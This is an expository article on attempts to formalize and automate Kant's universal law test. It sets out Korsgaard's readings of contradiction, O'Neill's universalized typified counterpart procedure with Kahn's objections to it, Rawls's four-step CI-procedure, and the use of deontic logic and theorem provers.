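# Automating Kantian ethics: O'Neill's and Rawls's readings of universalizability and the attempts to compute them

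## What does Kant's universal law test ask, and what counts as a contradiction?

Automating Kantian ethics means writing the moral test of the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) as formal logic or software, so that a machine can work out whether an act is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Kant held that all of morality depends on one principle, the categorical imperative. Most imperatives apply only to people with a certain aim. For example, the instruction to draw two intersecting arcs applies only to someone who wants to bisect a line. A categorical imperative binds every rational agent, whatever their aims. Kant worded his principle in several ways. Logicians and programmers have mostly tried to formalize the first, the Formula of Universal Law, because it reads almost like a set of instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*,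 the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls both took this formula to summarize a procedure for moral reasoning, and each worked out a definite version. Attempts to write such a test in logic began in 1976.

Kant states the universal law formula in his 1785 book *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, better known as the *Groundwork*: act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which a person actually acts. Kant calls it subjective because it reflects that person's own conditions, often including ignorance and inclination, while a law holds for every rational being. Philosophers usually write a maxim as "in circumstances C, do act A for purpose P".

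To find out whether a maxim could be a universal law, the agent imagines it as a law of nature. In this universalized world, where the agent also lives, everyone in circumstances C reliably does A for purpose P. The agent first asks whether they can conceive of this world with the maxim operating in it and, if so, whether a rational agent could will it. A maxim that passes both steps is universalizable, and acting on it is permissible. The test is meant to identify people who want a rule to hold for everyone else while they make an exception for themselves. It does not predict what will happen if the agent acts, and Kant does not suppose that one lie will cause everyone to lie.

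### Two ways for a maxim to fail

A man needs money but knows he will never be able to repay a loan. He also knows that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay. His maxim, in roughly Kant's words, is: when I think I am short of money, I will borrow and promise to repay, although I know I never can. The circumstances are the need, the act is the false promise, and the purpose is the loan.

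If this maxim were a universal law, everyone short of money would promise repayment without meaning it, and everyone would know this. Lenders would laugh at such promises, so nobody could make a credible one or get a loan by making one. Kant concludes that the law would make impossible both the promise and the man's purpose in making it. Philosophers call this failure a contradiction in conception. The contradiction arises when the man combines his maxim with its universal version. The maxim alone contains no contradiction, and people act on it every day.

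A machine will need the step from "everyone lies" to "no one believes" as a premise, and interpreters explain that step differently. Pauline Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, points out that Kant takes the law to be common knowledge in the universalized world and treats the collapse of promising as an immediate implication of it. On this account, promising is impossible from the start, because a promise that both sides know to be empty is not a promise. Other interpreters describe a practice that dies out after too many violations, which is a prediction about people and can be doubted.

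Kant's other central example is a prosperous man who sees people struggling and thinks it is no concern of his. He will take nothing from them and give them nothing. Kant grants that a world of such people could exist, and that it might even go better than one in which everybody talks warmly of sympathy but cheats when possible. So the man's maxim can be conceived as a universal law, but he cannot consistently will it as one. A rational agent who wills an end also wills the means to it. Human beings cannot foresee all the ends they will come to have, and their own powers will not always be enough, so they must will that help be available when they need it. If the man also willed a law that nobody ever helps, he would be willing something that rules out that help. This is a contradiction in the will, and it does not depend on whether he ever falls on hard times.

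The two failures produce different kinds of duty. A contradiction in conception yields a perfect duty, which allows no exception to suit the agent's inclinations. A contradiction in the will yields an imperfect duty, which leaves room for choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Thomas Hill, treats this as a difference in the form of the rule. A perfect duty requires that one never (or always) do A in circumstances C, while an imperfect duty requires doing A sometimes and to some extent. This makes it difficult to run the test on single acts, because a program can flag one false promise as a violation of a "never" rule, but no single refusal to help violates a "sometimes" rule.

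Only maxims can fail the test, and deriving a list of duties from those failures takes more argument than Kant's examples suggest. A translator's note in a modern edition of Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* argues that, except in the case of helping others, universalizability can only disqualify particular maxims. Showing that nobody may promise falsely *in order to get a loan* does not yet show that people must keep their promises.

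### What kind of contradiction?

Kant writes that a bad maxim, once universal, would "contradict itself", but he never says exactly in what sense. John Stuart Mill thought that Kant had found no contradiction and was really arguing from consequences, since he showed only that universal wrongdoing has consequences nobody would choose. Christine Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, explains that a Kantian cannot simply accept this and define a rational agent as one who rejects bad consequences, because the definition would assume what Kant is trying to prove, that rational agents must be moral. Korsgaard sorts the existing interpretations of the contradiction into three kinds, and most later work uses her classification.

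On the logical reading, the act becomes impossible. Borrowers in the universalized world would have to promise repayment where no such thing as a promise of repayment exists. On the teleological reading, whose main defender was H. J. Paton, the universal maxim conflicts with a purpose in nature or with a harmony of human purposes, because promises exist to create trust and universal lying makes them poorly suited to doing so. On the practical reading, the maxim defeats its own purpose. The man wants cash, and a false promise would no longer get him any in the universalized world.

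All three readings give the same verdict on false promises, so the differences between them hardly matter in that case. *Defending the traditional interpretations of Kant's Formula of a Law of Nature* explains that whatever fails the logical reading also fails the practical one, because an act that nobody can perform achieves nothing. The reverse does not hold, because an act can remain possible but no longer achieve its purpose.

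The logical reading can already answer a long-standing complaint against Kant, best known in Hegel's version. If everyone kept the money that others left with them for safekeeping, deposits would disappear. The complaint is that a world without deposits contains no contradiction unless we first assume that there ought to be deposits, which would make the test empty. Korsgaard replies that the contradiction lies in an agent using the deposit system in a world that has none, not in that world taken alone. The practical reading sharpens this reply because the embezzler's own plan depends on deposits, so no outside assumption about their value is necessary.

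### Promising and killing

Korsgaard calls promising a conventional act. It exists and works only because people follow the rules of a practice, and the practice ends when everyone breaks them. Killing is a natural act, which depends only on the laws of nature, so it remains possible no matter how often people do it.

The philosopher Paul Dietrichson had raised the difficulty with the example of a mother who resolves to kill her baby if it weighs less than six pounds. Korsgaard objects that this is not a proper maxim, since it gives no reason for the killing, and she supplies a better one, which is to kill children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. If everyone acted on that maxim, parents would kill children who cry too much, and then they would sleep. Such a world is hideous but conceivable, and Korsgaard remarks that it could happen in ours, so the maxim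 involves no contradiction on the logical reading.

Dietrichson proposed using the contradiction in the will to show that such acts are wrong. Korsgaard rejects this because in the *Groundwork* that kind of contradiction yields duties with latitude, like the duty to help, and the duty not to kill a child has no latitude. Killing a child is an injustice, which the law may rightly prevent by force, so a theory that groups it with failures of generosity misclassifies it.

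The teleological reading seems better suited here, because it can assign purposes to natural acts and instincts as well as to practices. In his argument against suicide, Kant says that self-love exists to further life, so no system of nature could make it a law that self-love destroys life. But people who want to die have no stake in whether the instinct of self-preservation works well, so they can will away both the instinct and its purpose. A parent willing to kill for a night's sleep could presumably disregard the natural purposes of parenthood in the same way. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, rejects this criticism, arguing that Korsgaard misunderstands what teleology does in Kant's argument. McCarty (2017), in *About the Groundwork*, also prefers the teleological reading but admits that it needs much more work. A further drawback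 for programmers is that somebody has to supply the list of natural purposes.

### The case for the practical reading

Korsgaard defends the practical reading, and her main argument starts from Kant's claim that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within reach, so far as reason governs the decision. Kant regards this claim as analytic, true by virtue of what willing is. To will an end, as opposed to wishing for it, is to think of oneself as the cause that will bring it about, and a cause works through means. Willing an end while willing that the means fail is therefore a real contradiction, of a practical kind. Since Kant already has this notion of contradiction, which suits the will, it would be odd if the Formula of Universal Law used a different one. In the false promise example, the man reasons "if I want ready cash, I should make a false promise", but he also wills the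 universalized world, in which that reasoning is false.

The practical reading also uses one notion of contradiction for both kinds of failure. In a contradiction in conception, a world where everyone acts on the maxim defeats the purpose stated in the maxim, while in a contradiction in the will, it defeats a purpose that any will must have, such as being effective in pursuing its ends. The logical reading needs a second meaning of "contradiction" for contradictions in the will, because Kant explicitly says that a world where no one helps others is conceivable.

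The practical reading also covers some natural acts. Korsgaard imagines someone who is second in line for a job and considers murdering the front runner. Universal murder would not make murder impossible. But the murderer's purpose is to have the job, and in a world where everybody kills for jobs, whoever has one is the next victim. The purpose fails because having the job requires staying alive. More generally, wanting a thing includes wanting to be secure in having it, and universal violence removes that security. McCarty objects that the example works only because employment is itself a convention, and that a maxim of killing people for some natural object would produce no such contradiction. The objection seems only half right, because Korsgaard's argument depends only on insecurity, and a cave or a fruit tree is no safer than a job if everyone may kill for it.

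The case of the crying child is harder. Korsgaard does not return to it after introducing the practical reading, but if we apply that reading as stated, the maxim appears to pass. The parent's purpose is to sleep, and in the universalized world this parent still sleeps undisturbed while other parents kill their crying children. The argument from security does not apply, because a law about children puts no adult in danger. A defender might reply that the parent was once a child and, had the law been in force then, might not have lived to want the sleep. But then the verdict depends on whether this particular parent cried a lot as a baby. Korsgaard wants to avoid a test whose results vary with people's desires, and one whose results varied with their childhoods would seem no better.

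Korsgaard concedes something close to this. Killing out of hatred or for revenge escapes the practical reading, because the killer wants an immediate result, not a lasting possession that universal killing could threaten. She replies that Kant had a different model of wrongdoing in mind, the ordinary temptation to make an exception of oneself. Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, shows that the gap is wider. Take the maxim of using a few people, with or without their consent, to save a larger number. If surgeons everywhere discreetly killed suitable passers-by for their organs, more patients would live. Universalizing the maxim therefore serves its purpose, and the maxim doesn't arise from illness or hatred. Yet Kant's Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating people merely as means, plainly rules it out, and Kant held that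 his formulas express the same law. This is a serious objection to automating the practical reading, since a program that applied it faithfully would permit the surgeons to kill.

In Kleingeld's alternative, the contradiction is between willing a maxim as one's own and simultaneously willing it as a universal law. Under a later addition, the universal law can also contradict the agent's standing will to have the means to present and future ends. On that view, a maxim of killing anyone who disturbs one's sleep fails because the agent would also will that they be killed under the same conditions, though it is less clear that this argument works if the maxim mentions only children.

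### Deontic logic, possible worlds and theorem provers

Before a machine can apply any of these readings, someone has to write it in a formal language such as deontic logic, which adds operators for duty to ordinary logic. Let p stand for a statement such as "Anna repays the loan". Then Op means that p is obligatory, Fp that it is forbidden and Pp that it is permissible (this P is unrelated to the P for purpose in a maxim). O is enough to define the other two. Fp is O¬p, an obligation that p not happen, and Pp is ¬O¬p, the absence of that obligation.

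| Notation | Reading |
|---|---|
| ¬p | not p |
| p ∧ q | p and q |
| p → q | if p, then q |
| ∀x, ∃x | for every x; for at least one x |
| □p, ◇p | p is necessary; p is possible |
| Op | p is obligatory |

Logicians explain the last two rows with possible worlds, complete ways that things could be. □p is true if p holds in every world under consideration, and ◇p is true if p holds in at least one. In the standard system, Op is true if p holds in every ideal world, meaning every world under consideration where everyone does what they ought. Logicians also assume in this system that there is always at least one ideal world. It follows that Op → ¬O¬p, which means that nobody has both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. Many duties depend on circumstances, such as the duty to apologize after breaking a promise. The two-place operator O(q | p), which means that q is obligatory given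 p, expresses these better.

In Kant's universalized world, everyone acts on the maxim being tested, so that world may be full of liars or killers. It differs from an ideal world, which contains only right action. A formal version of the test must keep the two separate, because it has to examine the universalized world and draw a conclusion about the ideal one.

Modal logic can express part of the logical reading. If Cx means "x is in circumstances C" and Ax means "x does A", the universalized maxim is ∀x(Cx → Ax). It fails if ¬◇(∃xCx ∧ ∀x(Cx → Ax)), that is, if there is no possible world in which some people are in those circumstances and all of them do A. The clause ∃xCx is needed because without it, a world in which nobody ever needs money would count as one where everybody in need of money makes false promises, and the maxim would pass. The formula leaves out the purpose, P, so the practical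 reading also needs a way to say that A would no longer bring about P.

A theorem prover is software that finds or checks proofs in a formal logic. The most important one here is Isabelle/HOL. Its user writes definitions and premises, states a conclusion, and either supplies a proof for the software to check or runs automatic tools that search for one. Other tools look for a counterexample, a small case in which the premises hold and the conclusion does not. HOL stands for higher-order logic, in which formulas can be about properties and functions as well as individuals, so the user can define a test once and apply it to every maxim.

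A proof of this kind shows only that the verdict follows from the premises. If a program proves that false promising is forbidden, the proof probably depends on a background assumption such as "no one believes a promise that is always broken", and the program cannot check whether that is true. Contradictory premises are a worse problem because in ordinary logic they entail every statement, so a program could prove both that false promising is forbidden and that it is obligatory.

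## How does Onora O'Neill test whether a maxim can be universalized?

O'Neill began working on Kant's test in the late 1960s, in a doctoral thesis that Rawls supervised at Harvard. The thesis became *Acting on Principle* (1975, second edition 2013). When she began, most English-speaking philosophers thought Kant's formula was too empty to guide anyone. O'Neill had first been drawn to mathematical models of rational choice, but gave them up, partly because they assume that somebody can list all of an agent's options. She then set out to show that the Formula of Universal Law, the barest of Kant's formulas, could guide action. *Acting on Principle* presents it as a decision procedure for maxims and, through them, for acts, and even as a "precision instrument" for telling obligatory, forbidden and permissible acts apart.

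### From a maxim to its universal counterpart

O'Neill tests the principle behind an act, because the act itself has no linguistic structure and so a formal test cannot apply to it directly. Forschler, in *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"*, quotes O'Neill's form for a maxim: "In circumstances C, I will do action A, to achieve end E." The end E is the purpose P from the previous section.

Next, the agent constructs what O'Neill calls the universalized typified counterpart (UTC) of the maxim. The agent universalizes the maxim by changing "I" to "everyone", and typifies it by turning the resolution into a description of what happens, as regularly as if a law of nature governed it. The maxim "I will do A if B" becomes "everyone will do A if B". A resolution is neither true nor false, so it cannot contradict a statement in the way that another statement can. The counterpart is a statement,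 which a logician can express in logic as ∀x(Cx → Ax) if the maxim's end is left out.

The agent then asks whether they can intend to act on their maxim and at the same time intend its counterpart, together with the counterpart's normal, predictable results. Any contradiction is between two things the agent intends, so the test doesn't require anyone else's agreement.

A maxim can also fail before it is universalized, because the agent must first be able to intend it without contradiction. Piper, in *How Reason Causes Action*, gives the example of someone who, out of iconoclasm, makes it a rule to ignore rules. According to Piper, we can imagine a community acting on this maxim, but the maxim's content is incoherent. A program that checked only whether everyone could act on the maxim would miss this incoherence.

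### The false promise, step by step

Kant's borrower needs money and knows he cannot repay it. O'Neill's test treats his case as follows.

1. The maxim is: when I need money (C), I will promise repayment that I do not intend to make (A), in order to get a loan (E).
2. The borrower can intend this maxim taken alone. Liars do so all the time.
3. The UTC is: everyone who needs money makes a false promise of repayment in order to get a loan.
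4. The normal, predictable result is that lenders stop believing such promises and stop lending on the strength of them.
5. The borrower intends to get a loan by means of a promise, so he must intend that the lender believe him. If he also intends the UTC with its results, he intends that no lender believe promises like his. He cannot consistently intend both.

The maxim therefore fails as a contradiction in conception, a result close to Korsgaard's practical contradiction. A machine would have to be given the fourth step, the premise about trust. O'Neill openly includes such facts in the test as predictable results. The test is formal in that the only failure it counts is inconsistency, but finding the inconsistency requires knowledge of the world.

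### What a rational agent has to intend

To identify a contradiction in the will, O'Neill needs an account of what a rational agent must intend besides the act itself. She starts from Kant's principle about willing the means to one's ends, which she calls the Principle of Hypothetical Imperatives, and adds several more principles in her 1985 essay *Consistency in Action*. Banham (2012) goes through them in *O'Neill and Kant on Rational Willing* and notes that the list is probably incomplete. The table illustrates each principle with the example of someone who intends to give a dinner for friends.

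| A rational agent must | How the host could break the principle |
|---|---|
| intend whatever is indispensable to the end | intends the dinner but not that there be any food |
| intend means that are sufficient for the end | buys the ingredients and plans nothing further |
| seek sufficient means where they are missing | has no stove and makes no effort to borrow one |
| intend the necessary and sufficient components of the end | arranges the meal but does not mean to have any guests |
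| keep specific intentions consistent with one another | plans to be at the theatre on the same evening |
| keep foreseeable results consistent with the underlying intention | serves a dish that will obviously make the guests ill |

A means brings about an end, while a component is part of the end itself. Having guests, for example, is a component of giving a dinner.

None of these principles mentions morality, so O'Neill's account avoids the circularity that Korsgaard warned against.

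Kant's prosperous man, who never helps anyone, violates the principle about indispensable means. Some of his ends require other people's help, but the universalized typified counterpart (UTC) of his maxim, that nobody ever helps anyone, rules out that help.

Kant's other example of this kind is a man who neglects his talents because he prefers an easy life. O'Neill finds a conflict with the principles about indispensable and sufficient means. People's projects depend on skills, and if nobody developed any, an agent might be unable to carry out even modest plans. Someone who intended universal neglect would therefore also intend to lack sufficient means.

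If nobody helped anyone, the prosperous man would still not have to help, and only his other ends would suffer. Forschler points out that Kant's argument therefore needs a further premise, that no one can rationally have immediate ease as their only purpose. Forschler finds this plausible but does not try to prove it. O'Neill's principles do not prove it either, since they specify what follows from having an end but do not supply the ends.

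### Why the maxim is an underlying principle

The borrower forms many intentions before he makes his false promise. He intends to ask a particular cousin, to ask on Friday, and to promise repayment in June. In the 1985 essay, O'Neill treats these as surface intentions. The maxim is the underlying principle that guides them, here something like getting money by deceit when he is short of it. Other people could act on the same principle at other times in ways that look quite different.

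O'Neill holds this view because she takes the test to be first of all for agents who want to know whether the principle they propose to act on is morally worthy. Judging whether the outward act is right comes second. Many other philosophers use universality tests to judge outward acts, and ask whether an act of some type would be right if everyone performed it. According to Banham, O'Neill's reading also answers the critics who defend a bad act by adding details to its maxim until it passes. For example, a borrower who resolves to deceive only cousins, and only on Fridays, has changed a surface intention but is still acting on the same principle.

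This reading makes maxims harder to identify, because an agent need not have the maxim in mind while acting and may be unable to state it when asked. Banham concludes that we infer maxims by connecting a person's actions, and that a single act seldom reveals one. Anyone who wants to give maxims to a machine must therefore interpret those actions first, which raises the question of who chooses the description. In the 2013 introduction, O'Neill writes that she would no longer treat the structure of maxims in "quite so austere and formal" a way as in 1975, though she still sees advantages in doing so.

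### What everyone can will, not what everyone would want

People often confuse Kant's test with the golden rule, which tells them to treat others as they would want to be treated. In *Consistency in action* (1990, first published in 1985), O'Neill groups the golden rule with several modern theories, including rule utilitarianism, Marcus Singer's generalization argument and R. M. Hare's universal prescriptivism. All of these make the verdict depend in some way on what people want, prefer or find acceptable. O'Neill objects that, on such theories, a suitable change in human desires could make any type of act acceptable.

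In *Fundamental principles*, O'Neill (1998) says that Kant's formula, which does not mention wants, appeals to what *can* be willed for all, not to what everyone does or would will. The golden rule allows a proud man who would rather fail than accept a favour to refuse to help anyone, because he wants no help himself. Under O'Neill's test, his refusal is harder to justify, because he must intend whatever help his ends require, however much he dislikes it.

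Forschler argues that the test still depends on a contingent circumstance, that everyone acts on the maxim. This is rarely the case, and a maxim that causes no trouble when everyone follows it may cause a great deal when only some people do. Suppose someone adopts the maxim of keeping promises as long as nobody has ever broken one, and otherwise breaking them whenever it is to their advantage. If this had always been a law of nature, nobody would ever have broken a promise, so the maxim seems to pass. In the actual world, where people have broken promises, it permits this person to break theirs whenever they would benefit. O'Neill's version has the same problem, because a UTC by construction describes a world in which everyone follows the maxim. She could reply that this is nobody's honest underlying principle, but the test for contradictions does not establish that claim about people.

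### How a pair of maxims yields three verdicts

If the test is applied to one maxim at a time, a maxim that fails is forbidden and one that passes is permissible, but the test doesn't identify any maxim as obligatory. O'Neill solves this by testing maxims in pairs. She calls two maxims contraries if their UTCs are contraries, meaning that the UTCs cannot both be true but can both be false. For example, "everyone helps when asked" and "everyone refuses when asked" cannot both be true if somebody is asked, but both are false if some people help and others refuse.

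An agent deciding whether to do A can adopt "I will do A" or "I will omit A", but not both. If only one passes the test, the agent must act on it because it is the only permissible option. O'Neill's rules cover every combination of results.

| The maxim | Its contrary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | acting on the maxim is obligatory, and acting on its contrary is forbidden |
| passes | passes | acting on either is merely permissible |
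| fails | fails | acting on either is merely permissible |

"Merely permissible" means permissible but not obligatory. If the maxim fails and its contrary passes, the verdicts in the top row are swapped. This happens with the borrower's false promise. The contrary of his maxim is never to make a false promise when he needs money. If everyone acted on that, promises would remain credible, and he could intend this world without conflict. So promising falsely is forbidden and refraining is obligatory.

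### Buying clockwork trains

The bottom row of the table permits people to act on maxims that have failed. O'Neill includes it because of maxims like "to buy clockwork trains but never to sell them". If everyone bought these toys and no one sold them, there would be nobody to buy from, so the maxim fails. But a person who buys toy trains and keeps them does nothing wrong. The maxim "to sell clockwork trains but never to buy them" is just as innocent, and it fails because if everyone sold and no one bought, there would be no customers. Both are what O'Neill calls non-reciprocal action maxims, which need other people to take the opposite role.

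O'Neill resolves this by judging a maxim together with its contrary. The two train maxims are contraries and both fail, so acting on either is merely permissible. Samuel Kahn notes in *Positive Duties, Kant's Universalizability Tests, and Contradictions* that O'Neill admits to going beyond Kant here. Kant would not have accepted that a maxim can fail the test and still be permissible. O'Neill justifies this on the grounds that the test would otherwise forbid harmless trade.

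However, the rule permits too much. In another paper, *On the Expressive Limits of Kant's Universalizability Tests*, Kahn mentions the maxim of raping but never being raped, which is one-sided like the train maxims. It fails because in a world where everyone raped, somebody would have to be raped, and the reverse maxim fails for the same reason. Since both fail, acting on the original maxim would be merely permissible by O'Neill's rule.

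One could instead appeal to O'Neill's later view of maxims and treat "buy but never sell" as a surface intention. The underlying principle might be to collect toys one enjoys, which easily passes the test. This seems a better answer for most toy shop customers, but it does not help with a devoted collector whose principle really is to acquire trains and never part with one.

### Kahn's contradictions

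Kahn's main criticism is that O'Neill's rules contradict one another. Kahn imagines four maxims of occasionally adding a human child, a human adult, a mealworm or a termite to a vegan diet. Each maxim is contrary to the others, because if everyone supplemented a vegan diet only with mealworms, nobody would supplement one with termites. If the two cannibal maxims fail and the two insect maxims pass, as any sensible test should find, the verdict depends on which maxims the agent happens to compare.

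| Maxims compared | Result of the test | Verdict under O'Neill's rules |
|---|---|---|
| child and adult | both fail | eating either is merely permissible |
| mealworm and termite | both pass | eating either is merely permissible |
| child and mealworm | only the mealworm maxim passes | eating a child is forbidden, and eating mealworms is obligatory |

Eating a child comes out as both permissible and forbidden, and eating mealworms as both obligatory and not obligatory. The mealworm result is awkward even for someone willing to drop the rule about trains.

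O'Neill's rule for obligation has the same form as the one in standard deontic logic, where p is obligatory if not-p is impermissible. The trouble is that a maxim has any number of contraries, rather than the single negation that a statement has.

Kahn considers several repairs. One is to forbid both maxims when both fail. That handles the cannibals, but it also forbids buying trains without selling them, although both buying trains and not selling them are permissible. Another repair is to call two passing maxims "permissible" rather than "merely permissible", since whatever is obligatory is also permissible. Eating mealworms then remains obligatory, because its maxim passes and the one about children fails. By the same reasoning, eating termites is obligatory. Nobody can follow both diets, and a duty to do one thing forbids whatever would make it impossible, so each diet is both obligatory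 and forbidden.

A more natural repair is to give every maxim a single contrary, so that "to do A" pairs only with "not to do A", but this has two problems. The two train maxims do not form such a pair. The opposite of "buy and never sell" would be "sell or never buy", which passes, so O'Neill's rules would forbid people to buy trains and keep them. People also do not deliberate in such pairs. Someone whose friend is moving house might resolve to help friends, to help friends move, or to help friends in general but not with moving. Kahn also rejects the reply that whoever helps a friend move thereby acts on the more general maxim of helping friends. A maxim is a principle by which agents govern themselves, and they do not adopt every principle that their behaviour fits.

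Kahn thinks the contradiction can be removed by counting a maxim as obligatory only if it passes and *all* its contraries fail, provided the rule for two failing maxims also changes. Kahn's practical objection is that nobody could ever use this method to find out that something is obligatory, because a maxim has infinitely many contraries and no human being could test them all. In *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant's Universalizability Tests*, Kahn adds that a test might still determine which maxims are obligatory even if nobody could use it to discover them, but argues that Kant's tests alone do not do even that. The practical objection is uncomfortably close to O'Neill's own complaint about rational choice theory, that nobody can list all of an agent's options.

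Having infinitely many maxims to check may not in itself be an obstacle, since a single proof can cover infinitely many cases, and a theorem prover can reason about every maxim of a given form at once. But the proof would have to show that every contrary maxim fails, and narrow maxims make that difficult. For example, the universalized counterpart of "if I am left-handed, I will never help anyone" conflicts with "everyone sometimes helps", but it still leaves plenty of right-handed helpers, so it does not obviously fail. Unless something excludes such maxims, even the duty to help others does not follow.

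### Principles and judgment

O'Neill's essay collection *From Principles to Practice* argues that even correct principles are not enough to tell people what to do, and that people also need practical judgment to find ways of putting them into effect. According to its abstract, O'Neill (2018) holds that we will never find practical algorithms, let alone ethical ones, that resolve moral and political issues. This is in tension with her "decision procedure" of 1975. The two can be partly reconciled, because deciding whether a principle is acceptable is a different task from deciding how to act on it in a particular situation, and an algorithm for the first task would not accomplish the second.

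A principle can be universal without requiring the same treatment for everyone. *Objections and problems for Kants ethics*, a teaching handout that summarizes O'Neill's replies to critics, gives the example that taxes should be proportionate to people's ability to pay. This principle demands different sums from different taxpayers, and somebody has to work out what each household can afford. The handout also reports O'Neill's view that principles are side-constraints, which limit what an agent may do but do not select an act. An agent usually has several obligations at once and must find a way to meet them all without breaking any prohibition. The contradiction in the will shows that the prosperous man may not refuse all help to everyone, but he must judge whom to help, with what, and how much of his week to give.

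## How does John Rawls turn the test into a four-step procedure?

John Rawls (1921–2002), the American political philosopher who supervised O'Neill's thesis, developed his own version of the test largely through teaching. In 1977 he began lecturing on Kant in his undergraduate ethics course at Harvard, and he soon offered students copies of his handwritten notes. He kept revising the lectures until 1991, and the philosopher Barbara Herman edited them for publication as *Lectures on the History of Moral Philosophy* (2000).

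Rawls explained the general approach in his 1980 lectures, *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, which set out the Kantian roots of his own theory of justice. A Kantian constructivist starts from a conception of people as free and equal, and derives moral principles from a procedure suited to such people. *Rawls on Kantian Constructivism* describes the lectures as the standard starting point for discussions of moral constructivism. In 1989 Rawls published an essay on Kant's own ethics, "Themes in Kant's Moral Philosophy". He called his reconstruction of Kant's test the categorical imperative procedure, or CI-procedure.

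The 1989 essay treats Kant's agents as both "reasonable and rational", as Bird-Pollan (2009) notes in *Rawls*. Kant's German has one word for both, but the English words differ in meaning. Rawls uses "rational" for pursuing one's own ends effectively and "reasonable" for accepting fair limits on that pursuit. Someone who exploits a strong position to drive an unfair bargain may be perfectly rational but still unreasonable. Rawls's procedure checks whether a reasonable person could act on a plan that is already rational.

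Rawls also distinguishes the procedure from the moral law, which applies to all reasonable beings, including God and the angels. Human beings have needs and inclinations, so they experience the law as a constraint, a categorical imperative. The CI-procedure adapts that imperative to the normal conditions of human life, so it can draw on facts about human beings that are not part of the moral law, such as the fact that they learn from experience.

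### The four steps

Rawls says that, apart from minor variations, he follows O'Neill's *Acting on Principle*. His steps are these.

1. The agent states a maxim: in circumstances C, I am to do X in order to bring about Y, unless Z. (X is the act and Y the purpose, the A and P of the first section. Z covers exceptions.)
2. The agent turns the maxim into a precept for everyone: in circumstances C, everyone is to do X in order to bring about Y, unless Z.
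3. The agent turns the precept into a law of nature: in those circumstances everyone always does X for that purpose, as if by instinct.
4. The agent adds this law to the existing laws of nature and works out what the world would be like once its effects had settled down.

Step 4 produces the universalized world, which Rawls calls the "adjusted social world". He assumes that it has a stable equilibrium and that people can work out its relevant features.

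The maxim at step 1 must be sincere and rational. It is sincere if it gives the agent's actual reasons, as a truthful person with no hidden motives would describe them. It is rational if it makes sense given the agent's situation, desires, abilities, beliefs and available alternatives. Rawls takes the requirement of rationality from Herman. Because of it, the procedure tests the morality of plans that already make sense for the agent. The borrower's false promise, for example, may well be his most effective way to get money, so he needs a moral test to assess it.

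The agent may act on the maxim only if they can intend to act on it as a member of the universalized world, and can also will that world itself and affirm it should they belong to it. A maxim that fails the first condition involves a contradiction in conception, and one that fails the second involves a contradiction in the will. Rawls pictures the agent as having a personal intention to carry out the maxim and a legislative intention, as if they had the power to enact the world that goes with it. The agent must be able to hold both intentions at once.

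### The deceitful promise

At step 1, the borrower's maxim is to make a deceitful promise when he needs money and knows he cannot repay it, in order to further his own advantage. Step 2 makes this a precept for everyone. At step 3, Rawls writes that everyone makes, "or tries to make", such a promise. At step 4, nobody can make one, even if they want to, because no one would believe it.

The words "or tries to make" change the kind of contradiction involved. Rawls treats the law at step 3 as a psychological one, which other laws can prevent from having its usual effect. The universalized world, where people keep trying to make false promises and keep failing, is therefore coherent. The contradiction appears only when the borrower plans to make a false promise in that world. Rawls argues that an intention is a kind of plan, and that it is not rational to plan to do what one knows one cannot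 do.

The test in the first section checks whether the formula ∀x(Cx → Ax) is true in some possible world, meaning one in which everyone in circumstances C does A. If A means "tries to make a false promise", such a world exists, and the maxim passes. To reach Rawls's verdict, a program must also represent what the agent intends to achieve and believes to be possible.

Rawls adds two assumptions about the universalized world, publicity and perpetuity. Publicity means that everyone knows the law that the maxim has become, knows that others know it, and so on. Perpetuity means that the world has always been in its settled state and always will be. Without perpetuity, the borrower could will that his maxim become a law from now on, and make a considerable fortune before lenders stopped believing such promises. Rawls holds that Kant leaves no such interval, since people in his example laugh at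 the promise immediately.

These assumptions fit together a little awkwardly. Rawls explains publicity by saying that people learn from experience and remember the past, but perpetuity means there was never a time when lenders trusted such borrowers and learned not to. Lenders might learn from some other kind of broken promise, or it may be simpler to stipulate that everyone knows the law, as Kleingeld does.

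The equilibrium is also open to question. The law covers only borrowers who know they cannot repay, and honest people need loans too. Lenders who could not tell the two apart might charge everyone more interest and keep lending, so some false promises would still succeed. Rawls does not consider this possibility in his discussion of the example. A defender could reply that the maxim should be broader, or that lenders would recognize the promise as false, but either reply adds to what Rawls says at steps 1 and 4.

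### Why indifference is harder

The maxim of indifference is never to help people in need or distress unless helping is rational given one's own interests. It does not quite fit Rawls's template, because it has an exception but no stated purpose. In its universalized world, nobody has ever helped anyone except out of self-interest, and everybody knows this. An indifferent person could still act on the maxim there, so it involves no contradiction in conception.

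Kant argues that the person nevertheless cannot will this world, because they may someday need help that their own law has made unavailable. Rawls objects that this argument proves too much. Suppose a woman wills a law that people help each other, and a neighbour needs a lift to the hospital just as she is leaving for her sister's wedding. She very much wants to drive on, but her own law requires her to help. If a law is unacceptable whenever it might someday conflict with what the agent wants, she can will neither indifference nor mutual aid.

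The same problem arises for every other moral rule, since each will sometimes frustrate people's plans. Rawls points out that this is part of what moral rules are for. (Elijah Millgram later asked whether the categorical imperative itself gives rise to a contradiction in the will.) Rawls concludes that Kant's statement of the test needs revising. He thinks we can keep Kant's main idea if we say more about what an ideal agent wills and what the agent knows when deciding whether to will a world.

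### True human needs

Rawls takes the phrase "true human needs" from Kant's late work *The Metaphysics of Morals*. These needs are what people require to enjoy their lives, and Rawls supposes that they are more or less the same for everyone. His list includes food, drink, rest, education, culture, and whatever people need to develop their conscience and their powers of thought and judgment. A rational and prudent person gives these needs priority over other wants.

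The agent can now compare the world of indifference with a world in which people help to meet each other's true needs, as long as they do not become needy themselves. Only the second world guarantees that those needs will be met, so an ideal agent can will only that one. The woman on her way to the wedding can no longer object, because arriving on time, though it matters to her, is not a true need, whereas medical care after an accident plausibly is.

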